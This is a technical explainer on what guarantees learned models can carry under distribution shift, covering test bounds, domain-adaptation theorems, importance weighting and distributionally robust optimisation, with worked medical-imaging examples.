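# Guarantees for learned models when the input distribution changes: what regularisation, data augmentation and adversarial training promise

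## What a guarantee about changed inputs has to state

Supervised learning fits a function, or model, to examples that each pair an input, such as a mammogram, with a label, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The model should also label new inputs correctly. Developers usually test it on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. Accuracy often falls when hospitals then run the model on images from another site or a later year. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a survey of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.

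A model learns from examples drawn from a training distribution P and, in use, receives inputs drawn from a deployment distribution Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on how bad the output h(x) of a model h is when the true label is y. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average of this loss over all of P is the model's error on P, written err_P(h), and likewise err_Q(h) for Q. Nobody can compute either exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), settles for the average over the n examples at hand and picks the best model from some class H:

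minimise over h in H: (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Q appears nowhere in this formula. Three common changes to it might help when Q differs from P:

- Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint, often on the size of the model's parameters, so that training favours some models over others that fit the data as well. Its usual purpose, as Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, explain, is to stop a flexible model from fitting the training set perfectly and then failing on new examples from the same P.
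- Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the examples that keep their labels, for instance mirrored or noisier scans. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe its aim as robustness to the realistic variations one expects in use, so somebody has to expect the right ones.
- Adversarial training also alters the examples, but by search. Within set limits, say a maximum change per pixel, an algorithm looks for the alteration that raises the current model's loss as far as possible, and the model then trains on that.

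### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its label y can be written as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y). The standard kinds of shift change one factor in one of these products and keep the other fixed.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the rule P(y|x) that links input to label stays the same. For example, suppose a model is trained to outline brain tumours the way radiologists do, using scans mostly from older patients, and a hospital then uses it on younger ones. The mix of scans changes, but a radiologist would still outline any given scan the same way.

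Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 cases were malignant in a test set from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Real data rarely show only one kind of shift; the patients at these sites also differed in age.

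Under concept shift, the rule linking inputs to labels changes. The review *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* gives the example of certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays, which doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. A model that learned the old rule perfectly would then mislabel these X-rays because it still follows that rule.

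The kind of shift matters because different kinds need different corrections. Recalibrating a model's outputs to new class frequencies often fixes label shift, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that the same correction may drastically degrade calibration when the real cause is covariate shift. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some shifts. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts a change of scanner as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues put it in a separate category, "acquisition shift". The separate category is safer for anyone who wants a guarantee, because if a new machine renders the same anatomy differently, one pattern of pixels can correspond to different anatomy on the two machines, and then P(y|x) has changed too.

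### What an ordinary test guarantees

Suppose a model errs on 500 of 10,000 held-out examples, an observed error of 5%. If the developers fixed the model before drawing those examples, each one is like a flip of a biased coin whose bias is err_P(h), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency can fall below the bias. In the one-sided form that Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n test examples,

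err_P(h) ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so the true error is at most about 6.2% with 95% confidence. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends the exact binomial calculation, which gives a tighter bound of about 5.4% here.

This guarantee is good because it makes few assumptions. It requires no theory of how the model works, only that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution and that the model is chosen without knowledge of the test examples. Langford calls the first requirement the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework. Cross-validation splits one dataset several ways and trains once per split, but the resulting tests are not independent because the training sets overlap. Gorriz builds separate bounds to allow for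 that.

What the inequality limits is the gap between an average and the error on the distribution that produced it. Kouw and Loog point out that it therefore fails across distributions. The damage is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose 10% of deployed inputs come from a region absent from the test, say a type of implant that no test patient had, and the other 90% are distributed and labelled exactly as under P. The test is no evidence at all about the new region, so the only safe figure for the error there is 100%:

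err_Q(h) ≤ 0.9 × 6.2% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 15.6%

Testing on more examples from P would barely lower the bound. Ten times as many would bring it down to about 14.8%, and infinitely many to 14.5%. The model may well be accurate on the new patients, but lowering the 100% figure for them requires either examples of them or an assumption that links them to the old patients.

### The parts of a guarantee

The 15.6% figure is a crude but complete guarantee about changed inputs, and any other guarantee needs the same parts.

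The guarantee has an ambiguity set, which is the set of deployment distributions it is claimed to cover. Here the set contains every Q that draws 90% of its inputs from P and the rest from any distribution. The ambiguity set of an ordinary test contains only P. If Q is unrestricted, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor, and Castro and colleagues remark that learning from the training set is then arguably pointless.

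The guarantee also states which quantity it bounds, in this case the average error. One measure of performance can hold steady while another gets worse. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. The decision threshold was based on data from 2016. After about two weeks the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Yet its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the retrospective study. A guarantee about AUC would have held, but it would not have prevented the high recall rates.

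The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times on newly drawn examples, the bound would fail at most one time in twenty. It is not the chance that the next patient gets a correct answer, or that the real Q lies in the ambiguity set. It also applies to only one model, so a team that tries 20 models on the same examples and keeps the best must divide δ by 20, which raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. When teams reuse a test set through many rounds of development, information about it leaks into training and the scores become a less reliable measure of real performance.

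A guarantee also has to state its assumptions. The 15.6% bound assumes independent draws, a model fixed in advance, an unchanged labelling rule on the familiar 90% of inputs, and a share of unfamiliar inputs no larger than 10%. Someone has to know that this last limit holds, because if the share were 30%, the bound would be about 34%.

Last, a guarantee should state what data would check those assumptions. Unlabelled inputs from the deployment site can show how many patients have the new implant, but checking that the labelling rule still holds takes inputs and labels observed together, as Kouw and Loog note for concept shift. Such labels can be slow to arrive and scarce. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to settle who had cancer in their retrospective study, and their deployment produced 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 cases. Only the cancers count towards estimating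 the share a system misses, so the n in Hoeffding's inequality is 73 and the margin is about 14 percentage points. Without target labels, some quantities cannot be estimated even in principle. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks most of the bounds it tabulates for shifted data as containing such a term.

### Measuring the size of a shift

An ambiguity set usually consists of all distributions within a certain distance of P, so what the guarantee covers depends on the choice of distance. To illustrate, suppose scans have noise level 0, 1 or 2. The shares at these levels are 50%, 40% and 10% under P, and 30%, 40% and 30% under Q. The labelling rule is the same under both. Model A errs on 2%, 5% and 20% of scans at the three levels, so its error is 5% on P and 8.6% on Q.

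The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as often the input x occurs under Q as under P. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In a discrete case like this one, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here, the distance between two scans is the difference in their noise levels.

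| Measure | Size of the shift from P to Q | Worst error of model A for any shift of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.6, 1 and 3 at the three levels; maximum 3 | 9.5% |
| Total variation | ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2 | 8.6% |
| Wasserstein distance | 20% of scans move two levels: 0.4 | 11% |

The last column covers every distribution over the three levels that is no farther from P than Q is. Under total variation, the worst case is Q itself, which moves 20% of scans from level 0 to level 2. With a cap of 3 on the density ratio, the worst case has 30% of scans at level 2 and 70% at level 1. Wasserstein distance depends on how far scans move, so more of them can make short moves, and the worst case shifts all the level-1 scans to level 2. The three guarantees differ even though each set is only just large enough to include Q.

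The measures differ more sharply when the shift produces new inputs. Suppose a recalibration turns every level-2 reading into 2.1 and leaves the rest alone. The Wasserstein distance is then a negligible 0.01 and the total variation is 0.1, but the density ratio at 2.1 is infinite because P never produces that value, so no finite cap on the ratio admits this shift. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes a similar criticism of several divergences built from density ratios, whose ambiguity sets leave out many relevant distributions. However, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds Wasserstein sets so large that the resulting bounds on rare, extreme outcomes are conservative. Density ratios suit a change in the mix of familiar cases, while Wasserstein distance suits small changes to the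 cases themselves.

### Training for the worst distribution in the set

Once there is an ambiguity set U, one can train for it directly. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average over the training examples with the worst expected loss over the set:

minimise over h in H: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

E_Q denotes the average under Q. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Modern versions mostly take U to be a ball around the training sample. If U is a Wasserstein ball of radius zero, the objective is the average loss on the sample, so DRO reduces to ERM (*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, 2015).

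In the toy case, suppose a second model, B, errs on 6% of scans at every noise level. Model A has the lower error on P, 5% against B's 6%. But B has the lower worst-case error in all three sets, 6% against at least 8.6% for A. Choosing B, as DRO would, raises the error on P by one percentage point and brings no benefit if the shift never happens. If the real Q lies outside U, the worst case over U no longer bounds the model's error under Q.

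### Theorem, certificate, score

Claims that a model is "robust" rest on three sorts of evidence, which are easy to confuse because each can end in a percentage.

A theorem about a method applies, before any training, to every model the method might return and every distribution that meets the assumptions. Covering so many cases can make its limit on the error too loose to be useful. For a finite class H, a standard theorem that Kouw and Loog quote limits the gap between true error and training error to √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ), where |H| is the number of models in the class and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 training examples and a million candidate models, the gap is at most 3 percentage points. A small neural network with a million 32-bit parameters is one of up to 2 to the power of 32 million candidates. The theorem still holds for that class, but the limit it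 gives is 3,300 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

A certificate is a computed, proven bound on the errors one trained model can make within a stated set of changes to its input. For example, it might establish that a classifier keeps its label for a given scan as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. The certificate no longer holds if the model is retrained.

A benchmark score measures one model on one sample of shifted data. Kelly and colleagues found that their system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one by the same manufacturer. If the cases are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality can turn such a figure into a bound for the population they were drawn from, but not for women imaged on a different scanner. Accuracy under attack is also a score, even when the model was adversarially trained with an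 objective derived from a theorem. The attack is one search for altered inputs that the model gets wrong, and a better search may find more.

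## What cannot be promised without assumptions about the shift

A hospital often has labelled scans from the training distribution P and many scans of its own patients, from the deployment distribution Q, that nobody has labelled. It would like to bound a model's error on Q from those two samples alone. The classical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider classifiers with two possible labels and prove that, for every classifier h in a class H,

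err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D(P, Q) + λ

The divergence D measures how much the inputs differ between P and Q, as the largest change in how often two classifiers in H disagree. The paper writes it as half the "HΔH-divergence". D never exceeds total variation, because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, and D is taken over disagreements only. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves.

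For the proof, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ, and let P(h ≠ h*) be the probability under P that h and h* disagree.

1. Whenever h mislabels an input, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of D, Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + D.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

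Combining these gives the bound err_P(h) + D + λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. The argument does not depend on the kind of shift, so the bound holds for covariate, label and concept shift.

For example, suppose each scan has a density score between 0 and 1, and each classifier in H labels a scan as cancer if its score is above the classifier's threshold. Scores are uniform under P. Under Q, three quarters of scores are in the lower half, and scores are uniform within each half. Two classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The interval whose probability changes most is the lower half, so D = 0.75 − 0.5 = 25%. If the correct threshold is 0.4 at both sites, one classifier is perfect on both and λ = 0. A classifier trained to a threshold of 0.45 then has 5% error on P. The bound on its error on Q is 5% + 25% + 0 = 30%, while its true error on Q is 7.5%.

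Now suppose the deployment site uses different diagnostic criteria, which put the correct threshold there at 0.6. The best compromise is 0.5, which errs on 10% of P and 5% of Q, so λ = 15% and the bound rises to 45%. The true error is 12.5%. The scans are the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot determine from unlabelled scans, however many it collects, whether its bound is 30% or 45%.

### Which terms the data can supply

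Labelled examples from P can be used to estimate err_P(h). In principle, D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training a second classifier to tell inputs from P apart from inputs from Q. This classifier has to be of the form "two members of H disagree here". If the best one available still errs 40% of the time on equal numbers of inputs from P and Q, the largest gap it can detect is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 20%.

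In practice there are two obstacles. One is sample size. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds a sampling term of

4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

where d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with d = 1,601. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. At 6,000 the sampling term is about 9, or 900 percentage points, and it takes roughly 400 million reviews to bring it down to 5 points. The paper acknowledges that its data are far too few for meaningful numerical bounds.

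The other obstacle is that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. An imperfect search underestimates the divergence, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on it. The estimate was still useful as a rough guide. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant product types gave higher error. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing.

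λ is harder, because it contains the error of h* on Q, and measuring that takes labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough such labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from P in the first place. They treat λ as negligible for the reviews, on the grounds that one classifier which gives weight to positive and negative words probably works for every kind of product. This is a reasonable argument, but it comes from knowing how people write reviews.

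λ also makes the bound loose when labels are noisy. Suppose P and Q are identical and random labelling mistakes keep even the best classifier at 10% error. Its bound is 10% + 0 + 20% = 30%. Redko and colleagues describe a variant by Yishay Mansour and colleagues that gives the correct 10% here. The variant replaces λ with a term involving the best classifier on Q, so it still needs labels from Q.

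### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the need for λ and D is not specific to this one proof, and that a cleverer algorithm could not avoid it. Their learner is given H, an arbitrarily large labelled sample from P and an arbitrarily large unlabelled sample from Q, and it must label every input. The paper examines which pairs of assumptions, out of covariate shift, small D and small λ, guarantee success.

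Ordinary training works if D and λ are both small. Since h* errs on at most λ of P, so does the best classifier on P, and by the bound its error on Q is at most D + 2λ, plus sampling error. Assuming covariate shift as well does not improve this guarantee, and it cannot replace either condition.

An example with 200 points on a line, numbered from the left, shows why covariate shift with small D fails. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from the even-numbered points and deployment inputs uniformly from the odd-numbered ones. Every training point has label 0 and every deployment point has label 1. Each classifier in H assigns label 1 to every point left of some threshold and label 0 to the rest.

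- Covariate shift holds, because a single rule ("odd means 1, even means 0") labels all the points.
- Any interval contains equally many points of each kind, or one more of one kind. Each point carries 1% of its distribution, so D is only 1%.
- A classifier with no errors on P can label at most one deployment point correctly, so its error on Q is at least 99%.
- λ is 99%, because moving the threshold to gain a deployment point costs a training point.

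A learner that guesses that the labels alternate would be wrong in a second world where the deployment points all have label 0. It receives the same data in both worlds, since it never sees a deployment label. Any label it gives a deployment point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on Q in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. The general theorem is that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling consistent with both assumptions gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. For the same reason, no method can reliably estimate accuracy on Q from unlabelled inputs alone.

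The construction for covariate shift with small λ needs a large D. Suppose the training inputs (P) are uniform from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. The deployment inputs (Q) all lie between 0.95 and 1, where training and deployment inputs again occupy alternating points. If the deployment labels are 1, the classifier that labels everything 1 misclassifies 10% of P and none of Q. If they are 0, a classifier that switches from 1 to 0 at 0.85 misclassifies 5% of P and none of Q. So λ is at most 10% in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which classifier to use.

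Normally no deployment input appears in the training set, so the problem with the alternating points also arises in practice. An image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 grey levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when possible inputs vastly outnumber the samples, the training and deployment samples are unlikely to share a point, and any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, and with a perfect classifier for Q in a small known class, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also shows that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often much cheaper.

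These theorems apply to learners that must answer every time. Algorithms that may refuse some inputs can promise more.

### Importance weighting and its price

Covariate shift does yield a guarantee if every input that occurs under Q also occurs under P and the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is under control. The ratio then converts averages under P into averages under Q:

err_Q(h) = E_P[ w(x) · (1 if h mislabels x, otherwise 0) ]

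In the earlier example of noisy scans, model A's error on Q is exactly the sum, over noise levels, of each level's share of P times its ratio times the model's error at that level: 0.5 × 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1 × 5% + 0.1 × 3 × 20% = 8.6%. Importance weighting weights labelled examples from P by the same ratios, either to estimate a model's error on Q or to train it as if the examples came from Q.

The guarantee is much weaker if we know only a model's overall error on P, and not where its errors lie. If no input is more than ten times as common under Q as under P, 5% error on P guarantees only that the error on Q is at most 50%. It reaches 50% if all the errors fall on inputs that are ten times as common under Q.

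A limit on the average of w² can replace the limit on its maximum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

err_Q(h) ≤ √( E_P[w²] · err_P(h) )

With a mean squared ratio of 4 and 5% error on P, the bound is √(4 × 0.05), or about 45%. It also covers some shifts in which w has no finite maximum. Neither bound is always tighter. For the noisy scans, the mean squared ratio of 1.48 gives a bound of 27%, while the maximum of 3 gives 15%.

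Redko and colleagues call such bounds multiplicative, as opposed to additive bounds like err_P + D + λ. Multiplicative bounds are most useful for very accurate models. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 held-out examples, the exact binomial calculation limits its error on P to 0.03%. If the ratio is at most 10, its error on Q is then at most 0.3%. An additive bound cannot fall below D, however accurate the model is.

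Weighting each held-out example takes into account where the errors fall and so avoids the worst case, but it makes the estimate less precise. A single error can add 10 to the sum instead of 1, so the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 examples grows from 1.2 percentage points to 12. Getting back to 1.2 points takes a million examples. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues regard the very large samples that weighting needs as unrealistic.

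The ratio is also unknown. Suppose the new implant from the earlier example, which 10% of deployed patients have, appears in none of 10,000 training scans. With 95% confidence, the implant's share of P is at most 0.03%, so the ratio for these patients is at least 333. The data give no upper limit on the ratio, because the share may be zero. If it is zero, the two distributions do not share support (the set of inputs that can occur), and weighting cannot lower the 100% figure for these patients. A guarantee that the supports coincide does not help much. If P gives the missing inputs a tiny probability, the alternating-points example still applies, because a training sample will almost never contain one of them.

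Weighting can also do harm when the labelling rule changes. Suppose we change the last construction so that training inputs fill the stretch from 0.95 to 1 uniformly, with label 1. Ordinary training picks the threshold at 0.85, which has the lowest error on P. Weighted training gives inputs in the stretch a weight of 20 and all others 0, so it picks a classifier that labels the stretch 1. This cuts the error on Q from 100% to zero if deployment labels follow the training rule, but raises it from zero to 100% if the deployment site uses the opposite labels. In both cases, the learner has the same data and λ is small.

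### Learning a representation that transfers

A neural network converts each input into a representation, a list of numbers, and then classifies that. This suggests looking for a representation under which P and Q are hard to tell apart, which would make the divergence small. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) compared three representations for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text and tested on biomedical abstracts. The divergence here ranges from 0 to 2.

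| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning had the lowest error. It describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features that are frequent in both kinds of text. The random projection made the two kinds of text about as hard to tell apart, but it discarded too much of the information needed for tagging.

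A low divergence and a low training loss together do not guarantee a low error on Q, because λ also depends on the representation. Suppose a network reduces each input to a single bit, which equals the label for training inputs and the opposite of the label for deployment inputs. If each class makes up half of P and half of Q, the bit has the same distribution under both, so the divergence is zero. The training error is also zero, but the error on Q is 100%, and so is λ when computed for classifiers that see only the bit.

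Less can be guaranteed without any information about the target. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) compares a representation learned from one source with a constant one, which maps every input to the same value and so forces the same prediction for every input. The paper assumes unlimited source data and a form of covariate shift, and it scores a representation by the highest target error of any predictor that uses it and is optimal on the source. Under minor further assumptions, for every target outside the source's support on which the learned representation beats the constant one, there are many on which it is strictly worse.

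Covariate shift puts no constraint on labels where the source has no inputs. If a learned representation leads to 80% accuracy on a new population in such a region, with two equally common classes, swapping all the labels lowers the accuracy to 20%, while a constant prediction gets 50% both times. Ruan and colleagues characterise the representations that succeed. These representations must keep the information needed for prediction in every domain and take the same set of values in every domain. Checking either condition requires knowing something about the target domains.

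### Are the worst cases rare?

All these results concern the worst labelling consistent with the assumptions, and one objection is that such a labelling seldom occurs in real problems. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves observe that adaptation clearly works in practice. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues concede that one can construct a labelling rule that some classifier in H fits on P but no classifier in H fits on Q. They believe such cases do not arise in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the labelling rule is "similarly simple" in both domains.

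The reply may well be right for many tasks, but it assumes that λ is small. Another way to make "simple" precise is to limit how fast the label probability can change between neighbouring inputs, which rules out alternating labels if the limit is strict enough. In either form, the assumption must come from knowledge of the subject, because the labelled sample from P and the unlabelled sample from Q look the same whether or not it holds.

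Another reply is to assign probabilities to the possible worlds. Someone who assigns a 99% chance to the world where every label is 0, and a 1% chance to the alternating world, can label everything 0 and expect an error of 1%. That figure depends entirely on the chosen probabilities. Results from fifty other hospitals would be some evidence for those probabilities if the next hospital resembles those fifty. If an adversary picks the inputs, it does not matter how rarely they occur naturally.

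Ben-David, Luu and colleagues propose that a good assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough for a guarantee, and possible for an expert in the field to judge. They think very few assumptions in use qualify. A radiologist can form a view on whether covariate shift holds, but that assumption guarantees little by itself. Assuming that λ is small guarantees more, but to judge that, the radiologist would need to know how well the best network in some class would do on patients whose diagnoses nobody has confirmed.

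Labels from Q reduce the need for such judgements. For a case modelled on their product-review data, Ben-David and colleagues calculate from their bound that with 3,130 or more labelled target examples, it is better to train on those alone, however many source examples are available. Testing a fixed model takes far fewer labels. If the model errs on 5% of 300 labelled examples drawn at random from Q, then by Hoeffding's inequality its error on Q is at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about how Q differs from P.

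## Using regularisation: which shifts a penalty covers

A hospital with no labels for its own patients can still bound a model's loss on them if it can limit how far its examples lie from the training examples. The loss must also change slowly enough. A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if moving an example by a distance t never changes its loss by more than L·t. Suppose that moving the training examples by an average distance of ρ turns the training sample into the deployment distribution Q. No example's loss rises by more than L times the distance it moves, so

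average loss on Q ≤ average training loss + ρL

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) gives this bound for every distribution Q within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training sample. If L grows with the size of the model's weights, penalising the weights lowers the bound, so regularisation can protect against a shift as well as overfitting.

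### When the bound is exact

A linear model with weight vector β outputs β·x, a weighted sum of its inputs. Moving x by a distance t changes the output by at most ‖β‖·t, where ‖β‖ is the length of β (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output, then L is ‖β‖.

For many linear models no smaller bound is possible, because some distributions within ρ of the training sample come arbitrarily close to it. The worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball then equals the training loss plus ρ‖β‖. DRO over the ball is therefore the same problem as ordinary training with a norm penalty of strength ρ. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) established this for convex losses, and Gao and colleagues dropped the convexity requirement. Their conditions are that

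- the loss is Lipschitz in the output and approaches its steepest slope as the output becomes extreme, as the absolute, hinge and logistic losses do in at least one direction;
- the inputs can take any real value;
- in classification, examples move but keep their labels.

The hinge loss shows why extreme outputs matter. It is max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is the output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. Suppose ‖β‖ = 4, ρ = 0.01 and every training example has a margin of 6, so the training loss is zero. Moving every example by 0.01 changes the margins by at most 0.04 and leaves the loss at zero. But moving one example in 10,000 by 100 can lower its margin by 400, which raises its loss to 395 and the average loss to 0.0395, just below the bound of 0.04. If pixel values have a limited range, such outliers cannot occur, and the bound from the penalty is still valid but pessimistic.

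A bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error rate, since every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. A worst-case hinge loss of 0.12 means the model misclassifies at most 12% of examples.

The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a few distant outliers can make its worst case infinite. The usual remedy is to require that the root-mean-square distance examples move is at most ρ. If only the inputs move, the worst-case squared loss is then (√(training loss) + ρ‖β‖)². With a training loss of 0.25, ‖β‖ = 4 and ρ = 0.05, this is (0.5 + 0.2)² = 0.49. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) compares the conditions for exact formulas of this kind.

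### Choosing the radius

Suppose two linear models, C and D, predict a tumour's diameter in centimetres, and the loss is the absolute error. C has a training loss of 0.50 and a weight norm of 4, and D has a training loss of 0.60 and a weight norm of 1. In regression the shift may change the target as well as the inputs, so Gao and colleagues replace ‖β‖ with the larger of ‖β‖ and 1. This makes no difference here because both norms are at least 1.

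| Radius ρ | Worst case for C: 0.50 + 4ρ | Worst case for D: 0.60 + ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two are equal at ρ = 0.1/3, or about 0.033. Penalised training selects C below that value and D above it. Developers usually set the strength of a penalty by cross-validation on training data, which favours the strength that works best on the training distribution P. The resulting model may be good for P, but the penalty strength does not estimate how far Q is from P.

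Even without a shift, the training sample differs from P by chance, and theory gives how large ρ must be to cover the difference. One approach is to make the ball large enough to contain P itself. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the radius must then be of order N^(−1/max(2, d)) for N examples with d inputs each. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a radius of 0.01 with two inputs but 0.40 with ten, and halving the radius with ten inputs takes 1,024 times as much data. For linear models, Wu and colleagues prove that a radius of order N^(−1/2), again about 0.01 for 10,000 examples, is enough for the worst-case loss to bound the loss on P, however many inputs there are.

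A real shift does not shrink as the sample grows. A new scanner that moves examples by 0.05 on average will move them just as far when the hospital has a million training examples. For a linear model the two allowances add up, because one covers the gap between the sample and P and the other the gap between P and Q. Here they total 0.06, and at that radius the worst cases are 0.74 for C and 0.66 for D. A team that used only the sampling radius of 0.01 would choose C.

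The size of the shift to allow for has to come from outside the training data. One option is to scan the same patients on both machines and average the distances between the paired scans. Apart from sampling error, this average is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance, because pairing is one way of moving the examples. It covers only the change of machine, not a change in the mix of patients.

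### Directions and labels

A Euclidean ball allows the same movement in every direction, but real shifts are usually larger in some directions than in others. Suppose C relies entirely on the tumour's shape and D entirely on its brightness. If the new scanner changes only brightness, by 0.05, C's loss stays at 0.50 while D's can rise to 0.65, yet the penalty for ρ = 0.05 selects D.

A better choice of distance fixes this, but choosing it requires knowing what the scanner changes. If the distance treats any change of shape or diameter as infinitely large, only the weight on brightness contributes to the penalty, and regularisation favours C. Chu and colleagues consider it an advantage of the DRO formulation that the distance can incorporate the structure of the data.

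Labels raise a similar problem because the classification result assigns infinite cost to changing them. Any distribution with different class frequencies is therefore infinitely far from the training sample, so no radius covers the earlier example of label shift between Duke and Emory. Gao and colleagues note that if labels can change too, DRO is no longer exactly equivalent to a norm penalty, although it can still reduce to a convex problem.

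### Sets that only reweight examples

Ambiguity sets built from f-divergences can cover a change in class frequencies. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(Q/P), where Q/P is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These ambiguity sets contain only distributions whose examples can also occur under P, so on a training sample the worst case reweights the existing examples, with weights that average 1. Doubling the share of a class from 10% to 20% means giving its examples a weight of 2.

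Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this form of DRO can reduce to ordinary training in classification. In the earlier example of noisy scans, DRO with a cap of 3 on the density ratio chose model B over model A, although A has the lower error on P (5% against 6%). But the weights there depended only on a scan's noise level. If every scan can have its own weight, the worst case triples the weight of each misclassified scan. The worst-case errors are then 15% for A and 18% for B, so DRO chooses A, as ordinary training does.

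Hu and colleagues prove that this happens for every f-divergence ball when the loss counts errors. Every error has the same loss, so a model's worst-case error depends only on its error rate on P. Ranking models by worst-case error is therefore the same as ranking them by error on P, except that models whose worst-case error has reached 100% are tied.

Training normally uses a smooth substitute for the error count, such as the logistic loss, and results for these losses need more assumptions. If the class contains every possible classifier and P is known exactly, DRO with a common substitute loss has a solution that predicts the same labels as the most accurate classifier for P. With limited data and a single output score, a solution of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence. In regression, by contrast, reweighting can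 make the model robust to shift if the model is trained on the same loss that matters in use, although outliers remain a problem.

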